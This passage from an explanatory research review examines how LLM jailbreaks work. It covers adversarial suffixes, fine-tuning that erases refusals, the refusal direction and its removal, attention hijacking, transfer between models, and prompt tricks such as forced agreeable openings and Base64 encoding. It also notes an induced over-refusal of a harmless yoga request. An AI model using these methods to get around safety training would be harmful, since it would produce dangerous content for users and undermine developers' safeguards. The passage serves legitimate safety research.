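| Poem, tokens | 88.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Points, tokens | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
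| Poem, embeddings | 96.4% | 3.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| Points, embeddings | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The results for lists support the feature hypothesis, because a suffix learned entirely from harmless answers got Llama 2 to comply with two thirds of harmful requests. But the poem suffix controlled the style of harmless answers just as reliably and hardly affected refusals. Llama 3 8B also gave harmful answers to far fewer requests with poem embeddings (5.4%) than with list embeddings (93.6%). A suffix can therefore activate a well-learned feature without jailbreaking the model, and it matters which feature it activates, at least on models with stronger safety training.

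Zhao and colleagues measured a suffix's influence by comparing the model's final internal state for a request and suffix together with its state for each alone. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match. With the poem embedding on Llama 2, the combined state correlated 0.95 with the request alone and 0.54 with the suffix alone. With the list embedding, the figures were 0.47 and 0.78, and with a string of exclamation marks, used for comparison, they were 0.99 and 0.01. The list embedding clearly had more influence than the poem embedding, but the correlations don't show why.

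One possible reason is that a model that has written "1." and started on the first point has in effect begun to comply. If so, the list suffix indirectly achieves the goal of GCG, which searches for suffixes that make the model start by agreeing. Asking for a poem doesn't commit the model in this way, because it can refuse in verse.

A simple check would be to ask for a numbered list in plain English. If that rarely worked on Llama 2, the suffix must contain something besides the style. It may encode compliance in general, since every answer in its training data did what the request asked. But the poems did so just as consistently, so general compliance is unlikely to explain the difference on Llama 2. It remains a possible explanation for Mistral, where both styles worked. The table also shows only the best suffix of each type, so the difference between poems and lists could partly reflect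 variation between searches.

### Styles in suffixes learned from harmful answers

Zhao and colleagues next looked for benign features in suffixes derived from harmful data. They searched for suffixes that made models reproduce the given answers to 1,000 harmful requests. The best token suffix obtained harmful answers to 77.8% of the test requests on Llama 2, about the same as the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes (76.7%). The best embedding suffix reached 100%.

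They then added these suffixes to harmless requests. One embedding suffix made the model write like a program in BASIC, an old programming language, and another made it repeat itself. These styles appeared in 54–63% of answers to harmless requests, and the same suffixes got harmful answers to about 90% of harmful requests. A token suffix produced bullet points in 78.6% of answers to harmless requests and got harmful answers to 77.8% of harmful requests.

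The bullet points resemble the lists that had worked when the search used harmless data. Format wasn't part of the objective, so the search with harmful answers may have found the same weakness. But if many of those answers were themselves lists, the suffix may just have copied their format.

In another case, an embedding suffix that encouraged storytelling produced it in only 28.6% of answers to harmless requests but got harmful answers to 93.5% of harmful requests. Unless storytelling was much more common in the harmful answers, something other than that style must have caused most of the jailbreaks.

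Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some suffixes produced no observable style. They say these suffixes may contain no feature, or one that people fail to recognise. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because the absence of a visible style doesn't count against it. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring what a new classifier could learn from the altered images, so nobody had to recognise the features.

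Picking the most striking suffixes out of many and measuring only those can also exaggerate how common the effect is. A researcher could instead count how many suffixes produce a consistent style in a random sample of successful ones, then do the same for failed suffixes and random strings. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a jailbreak suffix can produce a recognisable style, but not that suffixes usually work that way.

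### Fine-tuning on harmless answers

In their last experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on each style, which means they trained existing models further on a smaller dataset. Each dataset had 1,000 harmless requests and answers. Besides the poems and lists, they used answers that a model had given to harmless requests with the BASIC or repetition suffix added. The control dataset had ordinary answers in no special style. The table shows how often three of the models gave harmful answers after fine-tuning.

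| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary answers | 20.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Poems | 14.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Lists | 80.4% | 75.2% | 72.7% |
| Repetition | 89.0% | 70.2% | 73.5% |
| BASIC style | 52.3% | 91.9% | 99.2% |

Lists again did far more damage than poems, although Zhao and colleagues introduced the style in a completely different way, so the earlier difference is less likely to have been an accident of one suffix search. In the control, fine-tuning on ordinary answers hardly affected GPT-4o, so its large losses came from something about the styled data. For Llama 2, fine-tuning itself caused part of the loss, whatever the style.

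The BASIC and repetition data are also roughly comparable to the mislabelled photographs. In both cases, researchers used an attack on one model to make training data, and another model learned something general from it. GPT-4o lost most of its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless answers that the suffixes had helped to produce, though it never saw the suffixes themselves. But fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, which a suffix can't do, and can weaken safeguards in other ways. The result shows that refusals are fragile around certain styles of answer, but not that a typical suffix exploits the same fragility.

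So checking the data for harmful content isn't enough for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. GPT-4 had already removed any harmful requests and answers from these datasets.

### Strange text with an orderly effect

*Between the Bars*, a 2024 workshop paper, combines the two views. It describes jailbreaks found by gradient search as bugs that "induce" features, meaning the strings are very unlike the text a model normally sees but change its internal activity in a structured way.

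According to a reader's notes on the paper, the researchers compared each jailbreak with a similar string, made by swapping each token of the suffix for its nearest neighbour in embedding space. The model was much less confident in its next-token predictions on the jailbreak strings. An algorithm that sorted the model's internal states into two groups without labels mostly separated the jailbreaks from the comparison strings. The researchers then calculated the average difference between the two sets of states. Adding this difference to the model's internal states made it comply with harmful requests that had no suffix, and subtracting it made the model behave better.

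The separation into groups is weak evidence, because very strange text and slightly less strange text might separate even if neither affected refusals. The intervention is more persuasive because it changed the model's answers without the suffix, so the network must be able to produce at least part of the suffix's effect on normal text. But the jailbreaks differed from the comparison strings in both strangeness and success, and the average difference may reflect both. Comparing successful and failed suffixes that were equally strange would separate success from strangeness. The paper's account is plausible but has only modest support.

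The reader's notes also mention that glitch tokens appeared often in the jailbreak strings. If these tokens were responsible, suffixes would look more like isolated bugs. However, an automated search draws from the whole vocabulary, so it will pick glitch tokens more often than a human writer would, whether or not they help. The finding means little without a comparison with random strings.

In this paper, "bug" refers to how strange the input is, not to an isolated bug. A string that never occurs in ordinary text can still act on features the model learned from ordinary text.

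### Features packed into too few dimensions

A further hypothesis is that the vulnerability comes from how networks store what they learn. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more features than that if it lets the directions overlap slightly. This is superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ, of length 1, and strength aᵢ, the network's internal state is

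h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ,

and measuring that state along the direction of feature j gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every i other than j.

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It normally stays small because an ordinary input activates few features at once. An attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. For example, if 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the measured strength of j rises by 0.5, even though each feature contributes only 0.005.

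Elhage and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that superposition is linked to adversarial examples. They found that vulnerability to these examples more than tripled as superposition formed in very small networks. Gorton and Lewis tested the link further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) by training small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how rarely the features occurred in the data. Vulnerability generally increased as the networks represented more features per dimension, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

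Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so they tested only whether adversarial training reduced it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the classifier's internal activity from a limited number of features. Its reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained classifiers, which they took as a sign of less superposition. They acknowledge that this measure is indirect and that adversarial examples may have other causes.

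Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more exact predictions. They built small classifiers with more classes than internal dimensions, so that the features had to overlap. They then used each network's arrangement of features to calculate which small change to an input should be the most effective attack. Attacks found by an ordinary gradient search pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92–0.97, where identical directions would score 1 and random ones scored 0. In networks with one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

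They also explained why attacks transfer between these small networks. When the input features varied independently, networks trained from different random starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data had a strong pattern of correlations, the networks arrived at nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. Similar data can therefore lead to shared weaknesses even if the features aren't fragile patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described.

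The predictions were less successful on real photographs. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output and tested how well the overlap between classes predicted an attack's effects on classes other than the original and the target. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, the correlation still reached 0.79 under strong weight decay, a common training method that keeps parameters small. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

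Superposition is compatible with the account given by Ilyas and colleagues, since the features that interfere may all be useful for prediction. But it would make the problem harder to fix, because removing fragile patterns from the data wouldn't be enough if the remaining features still interfered with one another. Gorton and Lewis note that, if superposition is the main cause, greater robustness would mean giving up some of the capacity that superposition provides.

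Language models almost certainly use superposition. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B represents a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions. Neither of the 2025 studies attacked a language model, though, so applying their results to jailbreaks is a conjecture. The conjecture would explain why a suffix that looks like nonsense can have an orderly effect, because such an attack activates many unrelated features in combinations that ordinary text never produces. But the attackers in these experiments could change every part of the input by tiny amounts, while someone writing a suffix has to choose whole tokens.

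Superposition also can't easily explain why Llama-2-7B-Chat was so much harder to attack than the imitation that Meade and colleagues built from the same base model, because the two models probably packed their features about equally tightly. A direct test would be to train language models that differ in how tightly they pack features, give them the same safety training and measure how easily a search finds working suffixes for each.

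## What does a jailbreak change inside the model?

A suffix can only work by changing the calculation that would otherwise have produced a refusal. With an open-weight model, researchers can record this calculation and alter it while the model runs. Recordings show which internal quantities rise or fall when a jailbreak succeeds, but any of these changes may be a by-product. To get evidence of cause, researchers change one part of the calculation, leave the rest alone and check whether the model still refuses.

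### The residual stream and attention

For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer of the network adds something to it. If xᵢ is the list for token i at the start of a layer, the layer computes

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ), then xᵢ′ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ).

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. Many attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned way of weighting those tokens. The MLP, a small network, then processes each token separately, so only attention can carry information from the start of a prompt to its end.

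In a chat model, a few template tokens follow the user's message and mark where the answer begins. The model computes the first word of its answer from the last of them, so these tokens' residual streams are a natural place to look for what produces a refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer and template token, they averaged the residual streams for each group. If μ is the harmful average and ν the harmless one, the difference

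r = μ − ν

is a candidate refusal direction. They then used separate instructions to choose the candidate that was best at both preventing and causing refusals.

To remove the direction, they subtracted from every residual stream x the part that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding r at a single layer had the opposite effect and made models refuse harmless instructions. A Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

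The tests covered 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse by imitation and others by preference optimisation. Because Arditi and colleagues tested both removing and adding the direction, the results show that it influences refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the models' parameters. The edited Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 requests without its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but to only 22.6% with it. Llama 2 can apparently still avoid giving harmful answers in some other way.

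### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions instead of thousands. Harmful requests have an average state of (5, 4) and harmless ones (1, 1), so the difference is r = (4, 3). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). A state's refusal score is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second, so the harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4.

The table follows one harmful request through three invented changes.

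| | State | Refusal score | Movement against r | Movement at right angles to r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (6, 3) | 6.6 | – | – |
| With suffix A | (2, 0) | 1.6 | 5 | 0 |
| With suffix B | (5, −4) | 1.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Direction removed | (0.72, −0.96) | 0 | 6.6 | 0 |

Both suffixes lower the score almost to the harmless average, so they would work equally well if refusal depended on the score alone. But suffix B also moves the state in a direction the score doesn't measure, which might change how the model represents the topic or the kind of answer it should write. If those changes also affect whether a suffix works, the refusal score won't fully predict which one succeeds.

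### Refusal and harmfulness

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and they acknowledge that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. Later research suggests that harmfulness and refusal are partly separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes experiments that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model's internal activity still marked the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and proposes that some jailbreaks exploit this divergence.

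There may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of an ability, and for lack of information. The directions differed, although those for safety were relatively close together. But pushing a model along any of them had a similar effect. The model refused more requests in general, including harmless ones. Removing a direction left other components of refusal in place.

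The single direction is therefore a useful simplification. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted it from the newer Qwen3-8B and checked it with the same kinds of intervention.

### How suffixes divert attention

Arditi and colleagues also tested how one adversarial suffix changed the alignment of Qwen 1.8B's internal state with the refusal direction. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The model's state at the last token stayed closely aligned with the refusal direction when they added a random suffix, but the alignment fell to about the level of harmless instructions when they added the adversarial one.

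The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally give most weight to the harmful instruction, but adding the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to the suffix. This analysis was observational and covered one suffix on one small model, so it did not establish that the shift in attention caused the jailbreak.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* tested the causal claim on a much larger scale. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif combined their 1,200 Gemma 2 suffixes with 741 harmful instructions. They sampled 1,000 of the successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from different parts of the text to the suffix. Blocking it from the template tokens made almost every jailbreak fail, while blocking it from the answer's tokens had much less effect.

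The suffix must do more than produce the agreeing opening that the search aimed for. When Ben-Tov and colleagues started the answers with an agreeing phrase and blocked the same path again, most of the jailbreaks still failed. If the opening were enough, the answers would have continued despite the block.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. For 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same instructions, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. In most cases, the failed attack then succeeded. The path from the suffix to the template tokens is therefore necessary for nearly all of these jailbreaks, and the information it carries is usually sufficient to produce them.

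### Stronger diversion and universality

To measure how strongly a suffix dominates this path, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last template token by source. If Y is the whole output at one layer and Y_s is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

D = (Y_s · Y) / (Y · Y).

The scores of all the sources add up to 1. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, while the harmful instruction contributed very little.

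Across 350 suffixes, the more universal ones tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between universality and dominance at layer 20. The relationship also held among prompts that the model had refused, so it wasn't just a result of successful jailbreaks looking different inside the model. Still, a correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation unexplained, and it is weaker evidence of cause than the blocking experiment.

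Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether a developer could use this result to mitigate attacks without knowing which part of a prompt was the suffix. Of the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens, they reduced the 1% with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their size. On prompts chosen so that about 60% of attacks succeeded before the mitigation, this cut the success rate to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most about two percentage points.

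This is good evidence that unusually strong attention causes many of these jailbreaks. It is weaker evidence that the mitigation would last, because the test used suffixes made for the unprotected models. An adaptive attack would search for suffixes with the mitigation in place.

### Attention sinks

Language models often give the first token, punctuation and template tokens far more attention than their content seems to justify. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too.

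Weakening the influence of these sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening it increased attack success. Because the intervention changed attack success in both directions, it is good evidence that the sinks contribute to the jailbreaks. In the same study, each sink slightly changed the residual stream along the refusal direction, and over many layers these changes added up to a large loss of alignment with refusal.

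### Suppressed heads and surviving signals

A jailbreak can succeed without removing every internal sign that a request is harmful. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) compared attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct during refusals and successful jailbreaks. The attacks included GCG suffixes, long prompts full of examples, and prompts written by other models. The study measured how much each head contributed to the refusal direction, using only requests that the model refused without the attack and answered with it. Out of about 10,000 attempts, this left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

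About 20 heads in each model, mostly in the early layers, contributed less to refusal when an attack succeeded. Another 17 to 19, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more. A larger group responded to harmful requests in much the same way with or without an attack.

Yin and colleagues then suppressed the early heads on harmful requests with no attack. Suppressing eight of them raised the share of harmful answers from about zero to 95% on Llama 3 and 82% on Llama 2. Suppressing about 20 random heads produced harmful answers only 4% and 10% of the time, respectively. Losing these heads' contribution is therefore enough for a jailbreak. It is less certain that real attacks depend on this loss, and Yin and colleagues don't claim that attacks work only this way.

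The evidence that the other heads still respond to harm is less direct. Yin and colleagues traced each head's activity to the tokens that caused it. The attack text caused most of the increase in the middle-layer heads' activity, while the harmful request affected them about as much as it affected the suppressed heads. The middle-layer heads may therefore be responding partly to the attack rather than to the harm. The larger, stable group of heads is better evidence that a sign of harmfulness remains. Filters that read a model's internal activity may be able to use that sign.

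The surviving activity was also weaker. Average activity in the middle layers was 44% lower under attack than on plain harmful requests in Llama 2, and 28% lower in Llama 3. This helps reconcile Yin and colleagues' results with the near-complete loss of alignment that Arditi and colleagues saw in Qwen 1.8B. Arditi and colleagues measured the total at the last token, whereas Yin and colleagues looked at separate contributions, some of which can remain strong while the total falls.

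High activity alone is a poor guide to which features cause a jailbreak. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that switching off the features most active during jailbreaks failed to control the attacks. Those features may have had little influence on later layers, or other features may have compensated for their loss.

### Why some suffixes transfer

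The refusal direction also helps explain why a suffix works on requests it wasn't made for. Ball and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, June 2026) made 10,000 suffixes on each of two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, and used 100 existing suffixes for each of two larger ones, Vicuna and Llama 2. For every combination of request and suffix, they measured three quantities that correspond to the worked example: the refusal score of the request alone, how far the suffix pushed the state against the refusal direction, and how far it pushed the state sideways.

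The table gives the factor by which the odds of success changed when each quantity was one standard deviation higher, calculated from their regressions. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a value of 2 means the odds doubled and a value below 1 means they fell.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score of the request alone | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 0.94 |
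| Push against the refusal direction | 3.4 | 0.95 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Sideways movement | 2.6 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

Suffixes that pushed further against refusal usually transferred better, as the single-direction account predicts. But sideways movement also mattered on every model, and on Llama 2 it predicted success better than push did. On Vicuna, push alone had almost no relationship with success, but it clearly predicted success once the regression included all three quantities. Even then, the regressions left much of the difference between success and failure unexplained, particularly on Vicuna.

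The same three quantities predicted which suffixes made on Llama 3.2 would transfer to Qwen. Too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 for a useful analysis.

These are correlations. Ball and colleagues also tried to change the quantities deliberately, but the effects were small. When they rephrased requests, versions with higher refusal scores were slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Rephrasing also changes wording and sometimes emphasis, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal score. Changing the suffix search to favour larger movements also had a modest effect.

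### Similar models share weaknesses

Refusal scores describe what happens within one model, but transfer between models also depends on how alike they are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They measured similarity using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, then checked how often two models had the same neighbours. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, their similarity is

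|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the number of pairs they share divided by the number that occur in either.

A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on a similar model, but only sometimes a good predictor of its success on a dissimilar one. Models from one developer probably share both text data and safety training, so this comparison can't show which of the two explains the difference.

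The next experiment resembles one that Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023. Angell and colleagues trained three models, each to imitate a "teacher" model from a different developer. From the teacher, they used only answers to harmless requests. They added the imitator's own refusals to the training data to preserve its safety training. The imitator became more similar to its teacher in all three cases, with the largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, between a Qwen and a Gemma model. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then transferred better to the teacher, including suffixes made after the training.

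This is causal evidence that imitating a model's harmless answers increases transfer, even without copying its refusals. It supports the suspicion that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers helped its suffixes work on GPT-3.5. But imitation changes more than the similarity score, and transfer didn't track similarity exactly. A stronger test would train the same model to imitate a third, unrelated model. If transfer to the original target rose just as much, similarity to that target couldn't explain the increase.

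Angell and colleagues conclude that transferable jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, as well as gaps in safety training. The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that jailbreaks that gave the model a persona transferred between models far more often than those that put the request in a cipher. The study suggests that persona attacks use representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

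*One Leak Away* (2025) found a similar pattern among models with a common ancestor. The researchers used the internal activity of Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks would transfer to versions that others had fine-tuned. They call the ancestor "pretrained", but Meta had already given it safety training, so the result doesn't show that the weakness came from pre-training.

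### One mechanism or many?

If all jailbreaks work in the same way, one repair might stop many of them. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, investigated whether they do, using 25 types of jailbreak on four open models. For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average difference between the model's internal state with the jailbreak and its state for the same request without it. Most pairs of vectors had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, so they had a lot in common but were not identical.

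They then subtracted each vector from the model's internal activity during jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. A vector from one type of jailbreak usually stopped the other types too. Depending on the vector and model, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%. The vector from GCG suffixes reduced the rate to zero on all three models where they tested it, even though most of the other attacks were readable prose. Subtracting random vectors of the same size lowered the rate to 57–71%, partly because random changes can garble an answer. Adding a jailbreak vector to plain harmful requests produced far more jailbreaks than adding a random one.

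These interventions show that the vectors share something that affects the answer, but it may only be the attacks' end result, reduced refusal. Every successful jailbreak reduces refusal, so every vector probably points partly against the refusal direction. Subtracting a vector would then restore refusal regardless of how the attack had worked. In the version published at the EACL language-technology conference in 2026, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery are suitably cautious, concluding that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

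One study proposed that jailbreaks might work by making a request look less harmful inside the model. Most successful attacks did reduce the alignment between the model's representation of the request and a harmfulness direction, but the size of the reduction didn't match the success rate. For example, a persona attack on Qwen succeeded 97% of the time with relatively little reduction. The study describes this evidence as correlational.

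Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached a different conclusion, based on 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods on five open models. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity at the end of a prompt, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. On attack methods included in their training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model and over 80% on three of them. When the researchers left one method out of the training and tested the probes on it, accuracy typically averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. Accuracy was consistently higher only on the Mistral model, which had little or no safety training.

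Kirch and colleagues compared linear probes, which add up weighted activity, with nonlinear probes, which can respond to combinations of features. Using the nonlinear probes to alter the models' activity changed compliance more reliably than using the linear ones. This is causal evidence that the nonlinear probes detect features that influence jailbreaks. They conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different nonlinear features, so no universal direction explains them all.

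The probes' failure on new attack methods does not prove that each method works through a different mechanism. A probe can do well in training by learning to recognise which method a prompt uses, since some methods succeed much more often than others. Such a probe would fail on a new method even if all the attacks shared a mechanism. The interventions show that the probes' features matter, but they do not show that each method has a separate set.

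Attention patterns give some independent evidence that different jailbreaks share a route. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) reports that attention to the unsafe request declines during several kinds of jailbreak. But adversarial suffixes dominate the template tokens much more than the handwritten jailbreak did in the Gemma 2 experiments, so the route probably isn't equally important in every attack.

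The two sets of results are compatible if attacks affect the model's computation differently at first but similarly near the end. A persona prompt may change the kind of answer the model is likely to write, and a suffix may divert attention from the request, but both would eventually weaken refusal. Intervening at that late stage would stop many attacks, as the jailbreak vectors did, while a probe trained on the early signs of one attack might miss another. Researchers could test this by blocking the path through the template tokens for many kinds of jailbreak and comparing how often each one fails.

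### Why a mechanism does not reveal its origin

Knowing how a suffix suppresses refusal doesn't explain why the model is vulnerable. Arditi and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from models after safety training. That training might have created the direction, or it might have connected refusal to a distinction between harmful and harmless text that the model had already learned. Removing the direction would give the same results in either case.

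Attention sinks occur in GPT-2, which had no safety training, so safety training isn't needed to produce them. But similar sinks can have different causes. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced them to an interaction between three parts of the network, but noted that models lacking any one of those parts still have sinks. The same suffix could therefore exploit sinks that arose differently in two models.

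A fault can also involve a useful, general mechanism and still be easy to repair. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) examined failures that occur when a prompt repeats a token many times. The repetition disrupts the circuit that produces attention sinks, which the researchers consider crucial for fluent text. They fixed the fault with a targeted patch that didn't harm the model's overall performance. The involvement of attention sinks therefore doesn't show whether suffix jailbreaks are isolated bugs.

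To identify the origin, researchers would have to vary the training. They could give copies of one base model different safety training, make suffixes for each copy, and measure how strongly those suffixes dominate the template tokens. If the suffixes dominated to a similar degree in every copy but success rates differed, general training would probably be the source of the diversion, and safety training would determine how much diversion a model can undergo and still refuse. If some kinds of safety training greatly reduced the diversion itself, the way models learn to refuse would be a larger part of the cause.

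## What does safety training leave open?

Many jailbreaks are ordinary sentences that anyone could write without automated search. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that these jailbreaks exploit two failures of safety training: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They concluded that jailbreaks are "inherent to how models are currently trained".

### Conflicting aims and uneven coverage

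Companies train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These objectives compete when refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or writing an implausible continuation. For example, GPT-4 refused to list tools for cutting down a stop sign, but answered when the prompt also told it to begin with a cheerful agreement. The extra instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation.

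GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of 32 harmful requests without an attack, 22% when told to begin agreeably, and 6% when told to begin with "Hello!" Rules against the usual wording of refusals led to harmful answers on 25% of the requests, and the opposite rules led to none. The content of the instructions therefore seems to matter, although the gap between 22% and 6% is only five answers.

Mismatched generalisation arises because general training covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in English but answered it in Base64, a standard code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model had probably learned to read Base64 in pre-training, while its safety training probably included few or no Base64 requests. Encoding both the request and the answer worked on 34% of the harmful requests to GPT-4 and 38% of those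 to Claude.

The 32 requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own searches for weaknesses, so the models should have been well defended against them. Yet each model answered every request under at least one of the 28 attacks that Wei and colleagues tried. The strongest combinations of techniques worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 84% of requests to Claude. On 317 new requests that both models refused when asked plainly, at least one of the three best attacks worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. Wei and colleagues judged the answers by hand and counted any answer on the topic, however inaccurate. The figures therefore measure how often refusals failed, and are only weak evidence of how useful the answers would have been to a criminal.

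Claude was also an early test of training against a specific type of jailbreak. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and a popular role-play prompt that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 never worked on Claude. But Claude refused even a harmless request in the same format and remained vulnerable to other attacks, so the training seems to have taught it to recognise that type of prompt more than harmful content.

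### Why scale alone does not help

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method was the basis for GPT-4's. In simplified form, that method maximises

E[reward] − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model) + γ · E[log p(ordinary text)].

The reward is high for answers that people prefer. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and the last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. These two terms, weighted by β and γ, protect the model's fluency and knowledge, but they also keep it close to a model with weaker refusals. The same trade-off applies to a larger model trained with the same objective.

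Scaling up a model can worsen mismatched generalisation by adding abilities that safety training has to cover. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests, mostly because it couldn't understand them. Wei and colleagues therefore called for safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't judge a request written in a code it can't decode.

However, the role-play prompt that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to some attacks and less vulnerable to others, and it had also received more safety training. The comparison supports the claim that scale alone is not enough to prevent jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that larger models are less safe overall.

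Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the companies' training data, so their evidence for both causes is indirect. The two categories are also broad enough that an attack is easy to assign to one of them after it has worked. The theory is more convincing where it predicts new attacks, as it did in *Jailbroken* (2023). *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time.

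### Safety training a few tokens deep

Even when safety training covers a request, it may change little beyond the start of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. In their tests on 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Qi and colleagues then tested the effect of those opening words alone. The base model of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting its answers with a short refusal phrase lowered the rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. In ordinary text, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, and a base model has already learned this pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making those phrases likely.

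To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models at each position in a harmful answer. If x is the request and y₁ to yₖ₋₁ are the answer's tokens so far, the difference at position k is

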